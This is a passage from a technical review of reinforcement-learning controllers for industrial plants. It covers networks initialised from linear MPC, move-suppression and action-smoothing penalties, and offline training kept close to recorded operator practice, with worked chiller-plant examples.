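The next form is a full neural network that starts out as a controller engineers already understand. Linear MPC assumes that the plant responds in proportion to each move. Under that assumption, an engineer can solve the whole control problem in advance. The answer is a set of regions, each with its own straight-line rule:

u = Kᵢx + rᵢ

Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, build a network that exactly reproduces a set of rules, u = Kᵢx + rᵢ, before any training. Here x is the state of the plant, u is the action, and Kᵢ and rᵢ are fixed numbers for region i. The network also has trainable nodes in opposite pairs, whose contributions cancel at first. Training changes the nodes so that they no longer cancel, and the controller starts to depart from the original rules. Each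 region has its own extra nodes, so a change in one region doesn't affect the others. Training skips random exploration because the starting controller is already reasonable.

The test used a simulated reactor that has to stay below 480 K to avoid a runaway reaction. In 50 training episodes, the network never crossed the limit. DDPG, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that started from random weights, crossed it once in one trial and nine times in another. Over ten test episodes, the new network's average cost fell from 94.32 before training to 92.22 after, while the two DDPG trials ended at 664 and 604. Almost all of that advantage existed before training. Learning improved on the linear controller by about 2% and made four of the ten episodes slightly worse. For a gain that small, a plant that needs predictable behavior could run the linear controller instead.

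*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* (Braniff and Tian, 2026) compares the same kind of network with nonlinear MPC, which uses a more realistic model of the process. The nonlinear MPC had a perfect model without noise, so it serves as an ideal benchmark. The table shows total cost in three simulated processes. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

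| Process | Nonlinear MPC | Network started from linear MPC | Best conventional reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 1.772 | 1.788 | 4.396 |
| Four connected tanks | 587.8 | 1,075 | 1,025 |
| Extraction column | 43.11 | 57.05 | 2,148 |

The network's control cost was within 1% of nonlinear MPC's on the reactor, but 32% higher on the column and 83% higher on the tanks. A conventional algorithm had a slightly lower cost than the network on the tanks, but it settled more than ten times further from the target. Some conventional training runs on the tanks also failed by driving them to impossible operating points, which never happened with the network.

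How much operators can predict depends on what the plant ran before. If it used linear MPC, the new controller starts out identical to the old one. If it used PID loops, operators start with an unfamiliar controller of a type that many operators find hard to follow. In both cases, nothing in the structure keeps the network close to its starting point during training. Braniff and Tian rely on small training steps, which they describe as giving "heuristic confidence" and not a guarantee. An engineer can measure the drift by running the consistency test with the linear controller as the old version.

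### Leaving the network unrestricted

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned controller for heating and cooling units that sets a valve anywhere from 0 to 100% every five minutes, based on 21 inputs. The inputs include a "PID hint", and the reward includes a penalty for changing the valve position. Both may keep the valve near familiar positions, but neither forces it to stay there, so operators can rely only on the physics of the plant and its hard limits.

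An unrestricted network could in theory learn any of the other forms, but in practice it often does worse. In Bloor and colleagues' reactor, a network without the PID structure needed 128 neurons per layer instead of 16 to reach similar training scores. It still tracked poorly when the target was outside its training range or the feed changed without being measured. On the extraction column, Braniff and Tian's best conventional algorithm had 38 times the cost of their structured network, even after four times as many training episodes. More training might close these gaps, but when the simulation budget is limited, a restricted form may perform better as well as being easier to follow.

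### Whether operators find these forms easier

None of the studies of gains, equations or linear starting points asked operators to predict what the controller would do. Lawrence and colleagues write that a PID controller has a form that practitioners "can reason about and deploy with confidence". That is plausible for engineers, but they didn't test it. Hein and Labisch came closest by letting domain experts influence the choice of equation. They acknowledge that in their general approach, researchers first claim that a class of models is interpretable and then look for the best model in that class.

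That first step can produce an equation that operators find hard to follow. The experts' chosen equation uses only temperatures, which operators watch all day. The search could also have used the reactor's heat-loss coefficient, which the software has to estimate because no ordinary gauge shows it. An equation with that coefficient would have been just as short but much harder to follow from the control room.

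## Penalizing large and frequent moves

Restricting the controller's form prevents some surprising moves. An engineer can also leave the form unchanged and penalize large moves during training, so that the policy makes them only when the benefit outweighs the penalty. Process engineers already used such penalties in model predictive control before they had learned controllers.

### Move suppression

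MPC chooses its moves by minimizing a cost over the next several steps. MathWorks' *QP Optimization Problem for Linear MPC*, a documentation page for the company's control software, gives a standard version. With each weight and its scale factor merged into one number, it reads:

J = Σ [ q(r − y)² + v(u − u*)² + w(u − u₋₁)² ] + ρε²

Here y is a predicted measurement, r is its setpoint, u is the controller's output, and u₋₁ is the output one step earlier. The optional term with v keeps the output near a target value, u*. The last term penalizes violations of soft limits, where ε is the size of the violation.

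The term with w is move suppression. Without it, the controller will make a large valve move whenever its model predicts that the move would cancel an error, even if the error is partly sensor noise or the model is slightly wrong. The valve may then swing back and forth. Move suppression also helps when two inputs have nearly the same effect on the plant, because the optimizer may otherwise make very large, opposite moves in both.

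### Pace and destination

A controller that looks only one step ahead shows what the term does. Suppose that in the invented chiller plant, the cost of electricity grows with the square of the distance from 21 °C, and that the condenser-water setpoint is now 26 °C. The controller minimizes

(u − 21)² + w(u − 26)²

The minimum is where the derivative is zero, so 2(u − 21) + 2w(u − 26) = 0, which gives

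u = (21 + 26w) / (1 + w)

With w = 4, the new setpoint is 25 °C. At the next step the previous value is 25 °C instead of 26 °C, so the formula gives 24.2 °C. Each step multiplies the gap to 21 °C by w/(1 + w) = 0.8, so the gap goes from 5 °C to 4, 3.2 and 2.56 °C, and is about 0.5 °C after ten steps, or 50 minutes.

A larger weight only makes this slower. With w = 19, the gap shrinks by 5% per step and takes about four hours to fall below 0.4 °C. The setpoint still converges to 21 °C whatever the weight, because a controller holding it there incurs neither penalty. *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) similarly notes that, in MPC generally, the plant can be at its setpoint at steady state while the moves are zero.

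With a move penalty, operators therefore see a gradual descent instead of a five-degree jump, but the setpoint still ends at an unfamiliar 21 °C. Replacing the previous value in the formula with a fixed 26 °C, as the u* term in MPC could do, would give 25 °C at every step. The setpoint would stay there for as long as the plant's managers accepted the lost savings.

If a temperature is cheapest for only an hour, a heavy penalty may keep the controller from reaching it in time. A penalty on the size of the move, w|u − u₋₁|, can also make a controller that looks only one step ahead stop too early. With w = 4, the one-step controller goes straight to 23 °C and stays there, because each further bit of cooling would save less than the penalty it adds. A controller that counts the savings over a six-hour afternoon would go to 21.03 °C.

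The penalty also makes the controller choose the smallest move among equally good options. In the flat range that Huang and colleagues found, from 21.44 to 24.44 °C, a controller with a move penalty coming down from 26 °C would stop at 24.44 °C, since going further saves nothing. A move penalty may help operators most in such ranges, because it removes moves without reducing savings.

### Penalties in the reward

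The simplest version for reinforcement learning subtracts the move penalty from the reward at every step. *HOFLON* (2025), which also learns from logged data, does this for a paper machine that switches between grades of paper. Its penalty is a weight times the sum of the squared moves in stock flow, filler flow, steam pressure and machine speed. The policy needs to know its previous action for this to work, because the size of a move depends on it. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) adds the last three actions to the state.

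The shape of the penalty determines which behavior it discourages. The table shows five penalties applied to the jump, ramp and zigzag tracks from the invented plant, assuming the setpoint was steady at 26 °C beforehand.

| Penalty, summed over five steps | Jump | Ramp | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the move | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Logarithm of 1 + size | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Square of the move | 25 | 5 | 5 |
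| Square of the change in the move | 50 | 1 | 17 |
| Square of the third difference | 150 | 2 | 58 |

The third difference is the change in the change in the move. The penalty on the plain size of the move is again the same for all three tracks, and the logarithmic penalty is lowest for the jump. Squaring the move penalizes the jump most but penalizes the ramp and the zigzag equally. The ramp has a clearly lower penalty than the other two tracks only under the last two penalties.

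Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, tried the size and logarithm penalties on a simulated office building with seven zones. Every five minutes, the controller sets each zone's fan to off, low, medium or high. They measure fluctuation by squaring each fan's change in mode and adding the results, so a step at which all seven fans change by one mode scores 7. Their own controller scored 6.86 without a penalty, 4.01 with the logarithm and 2.13 with the plain size, a total drop of 69%. Its energy use stayed at about 138 kWh throughout, and the occupants' predicted discomfort barely changed. (The squared score counts large changes most heavily, which favors the size penalty over the logarithm.)

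The nine other controllers also became smoother with the size penalty, but all used 3% to 9% more energy. MPC's energy use rose the most, from 156.8 to 171.1 kWh, and it also left occupants less comfortable. Yang and colleagues credit their controller's design for the difference. It forecasts how the rooms would change if the fans were left as they are, and compares every candidate action with that. This could help it recognize moves that achieve nothing. However, the team trained each method only three times and reports a single weight for each penalty, so some of the other controllers might have done better with a smaller weight.

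Ahmed and colleagues compared squared penalties on the move, the change in the move and the third difference of the action on four standard simulated tasks, including a running robot, a hopping robot and a moon lander. The third-difference penalty gave the smoothest actions on all four tasks and cut their measure of jerkiness by between 39% and 79%, but it lowered the reward by about 30% on the running and hopping robots. In a simulated two-zone heating and cooling system, smoothing cut equipment switching by 60%.

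These results don't establish that the third difference is the best choice for a plant. Ahmed and colleagues gave all three penalties the same weight to make the comparison direct, but this made the third-difference penalty the strongest against oscillation. A continuing one-degree zigzag adds a penalty of 1 per step under the first penalty, 4 under the second and 16 under the third. The study's measure of jerkiness also uses the third difference, so the test partly repeats the training penalty.

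### Smoothing the policy directly

A reward affects the policy only through a learned estimate of how good each action is. Mysore and colleagues think this estimate is too unreliable to teach smoothness. Their method, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), subtracts two penalties directly from the objective J that the policy maximizes:

J − λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

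Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and λ_T and λ_S are weights. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, penalizes differences between the actions in two consecutive states. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, penalizes differences between the action in the actual state and the action in a state s̄ₜ made by adding a little random noise to the readings. In the chiller plant, the temporal term discourages the setpoint from changing between 2:00 and 2:05. The spatial term discourages the setpoint from depending on whether a sensor reads 25.9 or 26.0 °C.

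Operators can follow only a few of the controller's readings. Spatial smoothness helps them by limiting how far small differences in the other readings can move the setpoint.

Mysore and colleagues first tried CAPS on a toy problem in which the ideal action equals the remaining distance to the goal. Standard algorithms learned something close to on-off control, pushing hard in one direction and then the other, while the CAPS policies nearly matched the ideal. On a real quadrotor drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier learned controller.

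But CAPS can smooth too much. In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow a square wave and a cosine wave. CAPS agents scored −18.6 and −20.7, worse than agents with no smoothing (−14.3 and −16.6). Lee and colleagues' alternative, Grad-CAPS, penalizes the change from one move to the next, so the agent can move fast as long as it moves steadily. It scored −14.3 and −14.2. Training could still lower this penalty by shrinking every move, so they scale it inversely with the net distance covered over two steps. Zigzags cover little net distance, so they get a large penalty at any size.

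*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) keeps that penalty and adds one that targets predictability more directly. An extra output of the network learns to forecast the policy's next action from the previous state, and training penalizes the policy for departing from the forecast. Fine-tuning existing policies with a forecaster of this kind lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by 23% on the moon lander and 17% on the hopping robot, with no real loss of reward. The forecaster uses every input, though, so an action it forecasts correctly could still surprise an operator.

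Another approach limits how sensitive the policy is to its inputs. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. With K = 0.5, a reading that changes by 0.1 °C can move the setpoint by at most 0.05 °C. Some network designs build in such a limit, but they usually require more computation. A single limit for all conditions also has to be loose enough for the condition that needs the sharpest response.

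Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, instead penalize sensitivity only around the states that the controller passes through. They found that an earlier version of this method smoothed very little, partly because it averaged the penalty over all the data and so did too little about the states where the controller was jerkiest. Their version gives those states priority. They tested it on a four-legged robot whose reward already included smoothness terms. Under sudden sideways commands, the robot fell over without the new penalty but stayed upright with it. However, stronger smoothing worsened performance in a simulated task where the goal was speed.

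Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a temporal penalty can make a policy less sensitive to noise. Many methods include a spatial term because researchers assumed it couldn't. When two slightly different states can both lead to the same next state, the temporal penalty pulls the actions in both toward the action in that next state, and therefore toward each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the temporal penalty, which also uses squared differences. The effect depends on nearby states sharing possible next states, so it may be weak where they don't.

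Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, uses only the temporal term and raises its weight linearly from zero during training. Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell by 63.2% on average and by 91.3% in the best case. The average reward was never lower than without smoothing. They chose the weights to preserve reward, as a plant would also have to do.

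Raising the penalty's weight gradually made a large difference in some tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with the algorithm SAC, the average reward was 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with the gradual increase. Ahn and colleagues suggest that it's easier to learn what works and then do it smoothly than to search for good actions under a heavy penalty. On a real robot arm, CATS brought the hand within 10 cm of its target and held it there in 72% of attempts, compared with 50% for CAPS and 8% without smoothing.

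Spatial terms are riskier when the engineer trains only on historian data. Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, point out that such terms often use invented states, where the policy can't try its actions and correct its mistakes. They train the policy's rate of change to match that of the recorded actions. In a plant, a controller trained this way could learn how fast operators move a setpoint, including the fast moves they make in an upset.

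### Filters and hard limits

An output filter smooths the policy's actions before they reach the plant. The simplest kind moves the setpoint a fixed fraction of the way toward the policy's choice at each step. If the policy keeps choosing 21 °C and the fraction is one fifth, the setpoint goes from 26 to 25, 24.2 and 23.56 °C, the same values as with the one-step penalty at w = 4.

A policy trained without the filter learned on a plant that responded faster than the filtered one. When the water doesn't cool as quickly as it did in training, the policy may choose an even lower setpoint and overshoot. Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently when used with neural network controllers. Including the filter in the training simulator and giving the policy the filtered setpoint as an input should avoid much of the problem.

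Filters can also work together with a penalty. In *Suppressing High-Frequency Action Noise in DRL-Based Process Control*, Si, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a thermal regeneration column, which uses heat to strip sulfur compounds out of methanol for reuse. They tested three remedies for SAC, which picks its actions partly at random during training: a reward that limits the size of the actions, a low-pass filter, and a Kalman filter, which estimates the true value behind a noisy signal. The reward limit and the Kalman filter together worked best, reducing fluctuations by 85.5% in steam consumption, 82.8% in cooling water, 90.8% in sulfur concentration and 85.5% in the methanol added to replace losses. If the SAC baseline still picked actions at random after training, switching off that randomness might have achieved some of this reduction without either remedy.

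A hard limit on move size is stricter than any penalty. APMonitor's *Dynamic Control Tuning*, a tutorial on MPC, lists a limit on the rate of change and a penalty on it as separate settings. The invented plant's acceptance criterion allows no move above 1 °C. The one-step controller with w = 4 just meets this when the cheapest temperature is 21 °C, but if cooler weather lowers that to 19 °C, its first move is 1.4 °C. A hard limit of 1 °C would hold in both cases, and it would turn the jump into the ramp. It would not prevent a zigzag of smaller moves, so a penalty would probably be useful as well.

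### Choosing the weight

MPC engineers have traditionally set the move suppression weight by trial and error, first in simulation and then on the plant. Ahmed and colleagues report that weights for learned controllers also need tuning for each application.

A weight that works in the one-step calculation is too small for a controller that plans further ahead, because an early move toward 21 °C also saves electricity at every later step. For a controller that counts all future steps equally, the gap shrinks at each step by a factor f that solves

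f + 1/f = 2 + 1/w

With w = 4, f is about 0.61, so the first move is almost 2 °C instead of 1 °C. The engineer has to raise w to 20 to get f back to 0.8. A learned controller usually discounts later rewards, which puts it between these two cases. Changing the discount therefore changes the size of the moves even if the penalty stays the same.

The penalty weight should be large enough for the controller to meet the acceptance criterion's limits on moves and reversals in simulation, with some margin. A much larger weight makes the controller slower without making it noticeably easier to follow.

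### Upsets and slow drift

A move penalty also slows down urgent moves. Suppose the setpoint is at 21 °C when the lift falls too low, and the controller has to return it to 26 °C. If the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, the setpoint reaches only 22 °C after one move and 24.7 °C after six, which take half an hour. A chiller might trip before then. The 30 summer days in the acceptance test might not include such an event, so the engineer should add simulated upsets, such as a chiller trip or a sudden drop in load.

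One remedy is to reduce the penalty when the plant is close to a limit, or to drop it for moves that lead away from the limit. The hard limit on moves needs the same exemption. The controller will then act differently in an upset than it did on the ordinary days when operators learned to follow it. This is easier for operators to handle if they know the rule for the exemption, for example that the setpoint may rise at any speed when lift is low. Another option is to leave the urgent response to conventional protection logic, which operators already understand.

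Too much smoothness can also hide a change. The squared penalty for going from 26 to 21 °C in n equal steps is 25/n. It is 25 for the jump and 5 for the five-step ramp, but only 0.25 for a descent in 100 steps of 0.05 °C. A penalty on the change in the move is 0.005 for that descent. Both penalties are far smaller for a slow drift than for a change that people would notice. The drift would take more than eight hours. An operator who checked the trend once an hour would see a difference of 0.6 °C each time, and the next shift would take over at a setpoint that no one remembered changing.

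This does no harm if 21 °C is the right temperature. But a controller that follows a slowly failing sensor would produce the same smooth line, with no jump to make anyone check. An alarm on the total change since the start of the shift would catch both cases. If the threshold were 2 °C, the alarm would go off after 40 steps, a little over three hours into the drift.

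## Keeping the policy close to recorded operator practice

With only a move penalty, the condenser water in the hypothetical chiller plant still settles at 21 °C, a temperature unfamiliar to operators. To keep the final temperature familiar too, an engineer can fit a model of what operators do in each situation and lower the reward whenever the controller departs from it. The model is called the reference policy, and the amount subtracted is called the reference penalty.

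Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, without trying any actions on the plant. The examples come from the plant's historian.

### Turning historian data into operator decisions

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports that plants log manual interventions in audit trails and historians but rarely analyze them, and suggests that the limits and original purpose of historians may be the reason. A historian keeps one time series per signal, such as a temperature or a valve position, so the engineer has to reconstruct what the operator changed and what they could see at the time.

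The action to extract is the signal the learned controller will set, which in the chiller plant is the condenser-water setpoint, not the water temperature. Many data historians store a value only when it changes by more than a threshold, so the engineer fills the gaps with the last stored value and samples the result every five minutes to match the controller.

Most rows will then show no change. If operators move a setpoint twice a day, 286 of 288 daily rows are "hold", and a model that always predicts "hold" is right 99.3% of the time. The engineer should therefore judge the model on the few rows where operators moved the setpoint. Some of the "hold" rows don't record decisions, because nobody was looking at the display.

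Next, the engineer separates the operators' actions from the software's. In manual mode, the operator chooses the valve position, but in automatic mode the operator chooses only the setpoint and the PID controller moves the valve. A model of valve positions fitted to both modes would mostly imitate the PID rule. Control systems usually record the mode, so the data is easy to split. However, operators tend to switch to manual during start-ups or when something is wrong, so a model fitted only to manual periods learns how they act in those conditions rather than in normal operation.

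Pairing an operator's action with readings taken after it can make the action's effect look like its cause. Suppose an operator lowers the setpoint at 2:02, and the engineer pairs this action with the average readings from 2:00 to 2:15. The water has begun to cool by then, so the data seem to show that operators lower the setpoint when the water is cold. The engineer should pair each action with readings taken before it. A laboratory result should carry the time when the operator received it, which may be hours after someone took the sample.

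Different operators also do different things in the same situation, and the historian seldom shows why. *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) notes that experts in chemical plants often leave their strategies undocumented and find them hard to explain even to fellow operators. Instruments don't record some of the reasons, such as a phone call or a strange noise from a pump. The engineer can add the shift as an input to the model, pick out the 20 or so largest departures from usual practice, and ask the operators about those. The model will treat any variation that remains unexplained as random.

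### Fitting the reference policy

The usual way to fit the model is behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the readings. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, write the loss as the average over the data of

−ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action a in state s. They expect cloning to work well if the data cover the plant's conditions and contain good examples, and poorly otherwise.

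If the model can only output a bell curve of fixed width, this loss amounts to a squared error, and the best prediction is the average of the recorded actions. Suppose half the shifts in another plant hold the condenser water at 26 °C and the other half at 22 °C. The model will choose 24 °C, which no shift there has ever used. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) mention in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* that data from several human operators could make cloning difficult, although they didn't run into this in their experiments.

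A model that gives each temperature its own probability avoids predicting the average. It would put half the probability on 26 °C and half on 22 °C, but a controller that sampled from these probabilities every five minutes would keep jumping between the two. Adding the previous setpoint as an input solves this, because it shows which habit operators are currently following. It also makes it easy for the model to repeat the last value, which is another reason to evaluate the model on the rows where operators changed the setpoint.

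A model with low prediction error can still drift from operator practice, because small errors can take the plant into states that the data don't cover, where the model's next errors may be larger. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained a network to imitate a nonlinear MPC controller that adjusts a nuclear reactor's output to demand. They warn that an accurate component may still be unsafe within the larger system. In long simulated runs, a network that encoded fast and slow variables separately was more accurate and stayed within limits better than one that encoded them together. For the chiller plant, the engineer could let the model run a simulated plant for a week and ask operators whether the trends look like their own.

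### Trading value against familiarity

Let ref(a) be the probability that the reference policy gives to action a in the current state, and Q(a) the estimated long-run value of that action. Training chooses the controller's own probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / ref(a) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(π‖ref). It is zero when the policies match and grows as the controller favors actions that operators rarely take. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty. Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version.

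The probabilities have to add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

Q(a) − λ ln( π(a) / ref(a) ) − λ − μ = 0

Since λ and μ are the same for every action, ln( π(a) / ref(a) ) equals Q(a)/λ minus a constant. Therefore

π(a) = ref(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The controller starts from the operators' frequencies and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value.

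Suppose the load in the invented chiller plant is approaching the capacity of one chiller. Operators leave the second chiller off 80% of the time and start it early 18% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, they start it early and also raise the chilled-water setpoint. These actions save 0, 1 and 3 arbitrary units of electricity. With λ = 1, the products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, 0.18 × 2.72 = 0.49 and 0.02 × 20.1 = 0.40. Dividing by their sum, 1.69, gives probabilities of 47%, 29% and 24%.

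| | Leave it off (worth 0) | Start early (worth 1) | Start early and raise setpoint (worth 3) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.24 |
| λ = 2 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 0.48 |
| λ = 1 | 47% | 29% | 24% | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.5 | 8% | 13% | 79% | 2.50 |

Operators can't anticipate a random draw, so a plant would normally have the controller take the most probable action every time. At λ = 1, that action is to leave the chiller off, and at λ = 0.5 it is to start the chiller and raise the setpoint. The most probable action changes at about λ = 0.81, and it is never to start the chiller early without raising the setpoint. Lowering the weight λ gradually can therefore produce a sudden change in what operators see.

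An action that operators never took has a frequency of zero, and multiplying by any factor leaves it at zero. The controller will therefore hold the condenser-water setpoint at the operators' 26 °C whatever the weight, which rules out any saving from changing it.

Engineers can get around this by modeling the operators with a bell curve, which gives every temperature at least some probability. If the controller's output is a bell curve of the same width σ, centered on u, the KL divergence is (u − 26)²/(2σ²). This is the squared penalty that MPC can put on the distance from a fixed target, here 26 °C. With the electricity cost used for the move penalty, (u − 21)², and a λ of 2, the controller settles at 25 °C if σ is 0.5 °C and at 25.7 °C if σ is 0.25 °C. The penalty is stricter where operators vary less. But the invented operators don't vary at all, so the engineer has to make up σ, and that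 choice largely determines the savings.

### The opposite direction

KL divergence isn't symmetric. KL(ref‖π) averages over the operators' actions instead of the controller's:

Σ ref(a) ln( ref(a) / π(a) )

KL(ref‖π) becomes infinite if the controller never does something that operators sometimes do, whereas KL(π‖ref) becomes infinite if the controller sometimes does something that operators never do. A controller that always leaves the second chiller off has a KL(π‖ref) of only 0.22, because operators usually leave it off too, but its KL(ref‖π) is infinite because they sometimes turn it on.

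The difference matters most for untried actions. Suppose a model estimates a value of 4 for a fourth action that operators have never taken. With λ = 1, a penalty on KL(π‖ref) leaves that action's probability at zero, while a penalty on KL(ref‖π) raises it to 72%. Under the second penalty, the three recorded actions keep probabilities of 20%, 6% and 2%, so the controller still takes all of them, but only 28% of the time in total.

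The estimate of 4 may also be badly wrong, because the data contain no example of the action. Durkin and colleagues explain that training on fixed data tends to overestimate the value of unseen actions, which leads the policy to prefer them. Offline methods keep a policy close to the data mainly for this reason, and familiarity to operators is a useful side effect.

KL(ref‖π) is safer when training uses only recorded actions. Some methods imitate the recorded data but give more weight to actions with better estimated outcomes. If the weights are exp(Q/λ) and the policy can represent any probability distribution, the trained policy follows the same formula as before, ref × exp(Q/λ), and actions operators never tried keep zero probability. If the policy is a single bell curve, it will again average two good habits and favor actions between them.

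### Choosing the weight

It is hard to choose the best λ from recorded data alone. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each recorded day's result by how likely the new policy was to take that day's actions, relative to the operators. In the example, the probability of the rare action rises from 2% to 79% at λ = 0.5, so a day on which an operator took it once counts about 40 times. A day on which an operator took it twice counts more than 1,500 times, and the estimate then depends on a few unusual days.

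Data from conventional controllers are worse for this purpose. Bloor and colleagues point out in their process-engineering survey that most industrial controllers always give the same output in the same state. A recorded day is therefore useless if the new policy chooses a different output. Equipment wear also makes old data less relevant.

If the plant has a simulator, the engineer can train policies with several values of the weight, run each one, and keep the lowest-cost policy that meets the acceptance criterion. However, when Swazinna and colleagues trained policies with MOPO, an existing offline method, over a range of weights, a small change in the weight often produced very different behavior.

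### Letting the user set the closeness

Swazinna and colleagues at Siemens developed LION, an algorithm that trains a single policy for all weights and lets the user choose the weight while the controller is running. Their weight, written here as f for freedom, runs in the opposite direction from λ. At f = 0 the policy imitates the recorded behavior, and at f = 1 it optimizes only for reward.

Training begins with two kinds of model. One is a clone of the recorded policy. The other is a group of four networks that predict how the plant will respond. LION then simulates runs of 100 steps with these networks and minimizes

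−Σ γᵗ [ f · e(sₜ, aₜ) − (1 − f) · (aₜ − ref(sₜ))² ]

Here e is the lowest of the four networks' reward predictions, and ref(s) is the clone's action. Using the lowest prediction makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's mistake. Each run uses a random value of f, which the policy receives alongside the plant readings.

Two training details were important for reproducing the original behavior. Training draws most values of f close to 0 or 1, because the policy at f = 0 didn't match the original performance when the values were evenly spread. Training also penalizes the policy at f = 0 for departing from the recorded actions themselves. Without this extra penalty, the policy could follow the clone into simulated states that the data never contained.

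Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with features common to many industrial systems, such as noise and delayed effects. The controller adjusts three inputs to try to keep both consumption and fatigue low, though lowering one usually raises the other. Each of the 16 datasets contains 100,000 steps. Fifteen come from a good, mediocre or bad policy mixed with 0 to 80% random actions, and the last is entirely random. None of the data came from people, and even the good policy, which stands in for an expert, was produced by reinforcement learning.

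As f increased, the distance from the original policy rose steadily on every dataset, while the return usually rose to a single peak and then fell. Errors in the plant models probably caused the fall. When Swazinna and colleagues used a single model instead of four, the return fell earlier and further on the mediocre and good datasets. At the best setting of f, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of the 16 datasets and came close on the other three.

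Earlier methods performed well on some datasets and very badly on others. One of them, WSBC, scored −243 on a dataset whose original policy scored −75. A user who starts LION at f = 0 should begin near −75 and can stop adjusting f before the score gets worse.

Swazinna and colleagues suggest a cautious strategy. The user starts at 0, raises f by 0.05 at a time, and returns to the previous setting as soon as performance drops. They report the results on three datasets, where returns closer to zero are better:

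| Dataset | Where LION stopped | LION's return | MOPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad policy, 40% random | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre policy, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Good policy, 60% random | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

A real plant would need to go more slowly. Changes in weather can hide a small difference in electricity use, so each step might need two weeks of data, and raising f from 0 to 1 would then take 40 weeks. Operators would at least have two weeks to get used to each setting. Letting each shift choose its own f would be a mistake, because the next shift would take over a controller that behaves differently from the one it knew.

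The approach also depends on good plant models. A version that estimated long-run value directly, without simulating the plant, behaved the same at every setting. The distance in the results is an average, so a steadily rising curve doesn't rule out a large surprise in one state.

### Separate terms for value, familiarity and moves

*HOFLON* doesn't train a policy to choose actions. Offline, it learns to score them, and while the plant is running, it searches at every step for the action that maximizes

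Q(s, a) − λ₁ · φ(s, a) − λ₂ · ‖a − a₋₁‖²

The first term is the predicted long-run reward, fitted to what followed each recorded action. The second measures how unusual the combination of state and action is. A network trained on recorded combinations compresses the combination into four numbers and reconstructs it from them. φ is the size of the reconstruction error, which is larger for unusual combinations. The last term is a move penalty.

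Keeping the terms separate lets an engineer change their weights without retraining and see whether the controller rejected an action for its low value, high φ or large move. The search took about a quarter of a second in a reactor simulation with 30-minute steps. But φ depends on the state as well as the action, so every action may have a high φ in an unfamiliar state, in which case the term does little to distinguish between them.

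The task in the reactor simulation was to start up a polymer reactor without overheating it. Over 100 runs, the controllers in the original data earned an average reward of 10,135. Implicit Q-learning, an established method that clones recorded actions and gives better ones more weight, earned 10,583. HOFLON earned 13,044, about 29% more than the original controllers. Its reward varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 139 compared with 1,561. In the paper-machine simulation, HOFLON tracked ash and moisture better than the original controllers but tracked the paper's weight somewhat worse.

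The paper presents the method as a way to preserve the skills of retiring operators, but its "historical" data came from simulated PI controllers. Each of the 100 runs in a dataset used different random gains, so some settled quickly and others oscillated. This mixture is easier to outperform than an experienced operator. The data also contain no shift habits, interruptions, or decisions made for reasons the instruments didn't record. The researchers chose one set of weights for each simulation and didn't test whether anyone found the resulting behavior familiar.

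### Data from real plants

Some groups have worked with records from real plants. The Bloor survey describes work by Park, Choi and colleagues on an industrial dividing wall column, a distillation column with an internal wall that lets it do the work of two columns. They trained a temperature controller on the column's operating history, using a method that had to account for how operators typically choose from a few distinct actions and base each decision on what happened before. They then continued training the controller on the real column. Without a reference penalty during such further training, the policy can drift away from the operators' practice.

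The survey also mentions a controller that Deng, Sierla and colleagues trained on factory data to control the flatness of rolled steel strip. Its objective combines the estimated value with a squared penalty for departing from recorded actions, much like the bell-curve example.

In *EKG-AC*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) narrow the set of possible actions before comparing their estimated values. One network generates candidate actions that resemble the recorded sequences, expert knowledge steers it toward ones that suit the current conditions, and a second network picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. They report better performance than other methods and behavior close to expert decisions on two real industrial processes. An engineer using this design doesn't have to decide how much saving justifies a less familiar action, but the controller can't choose a good action that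 the first network doesn't generate.

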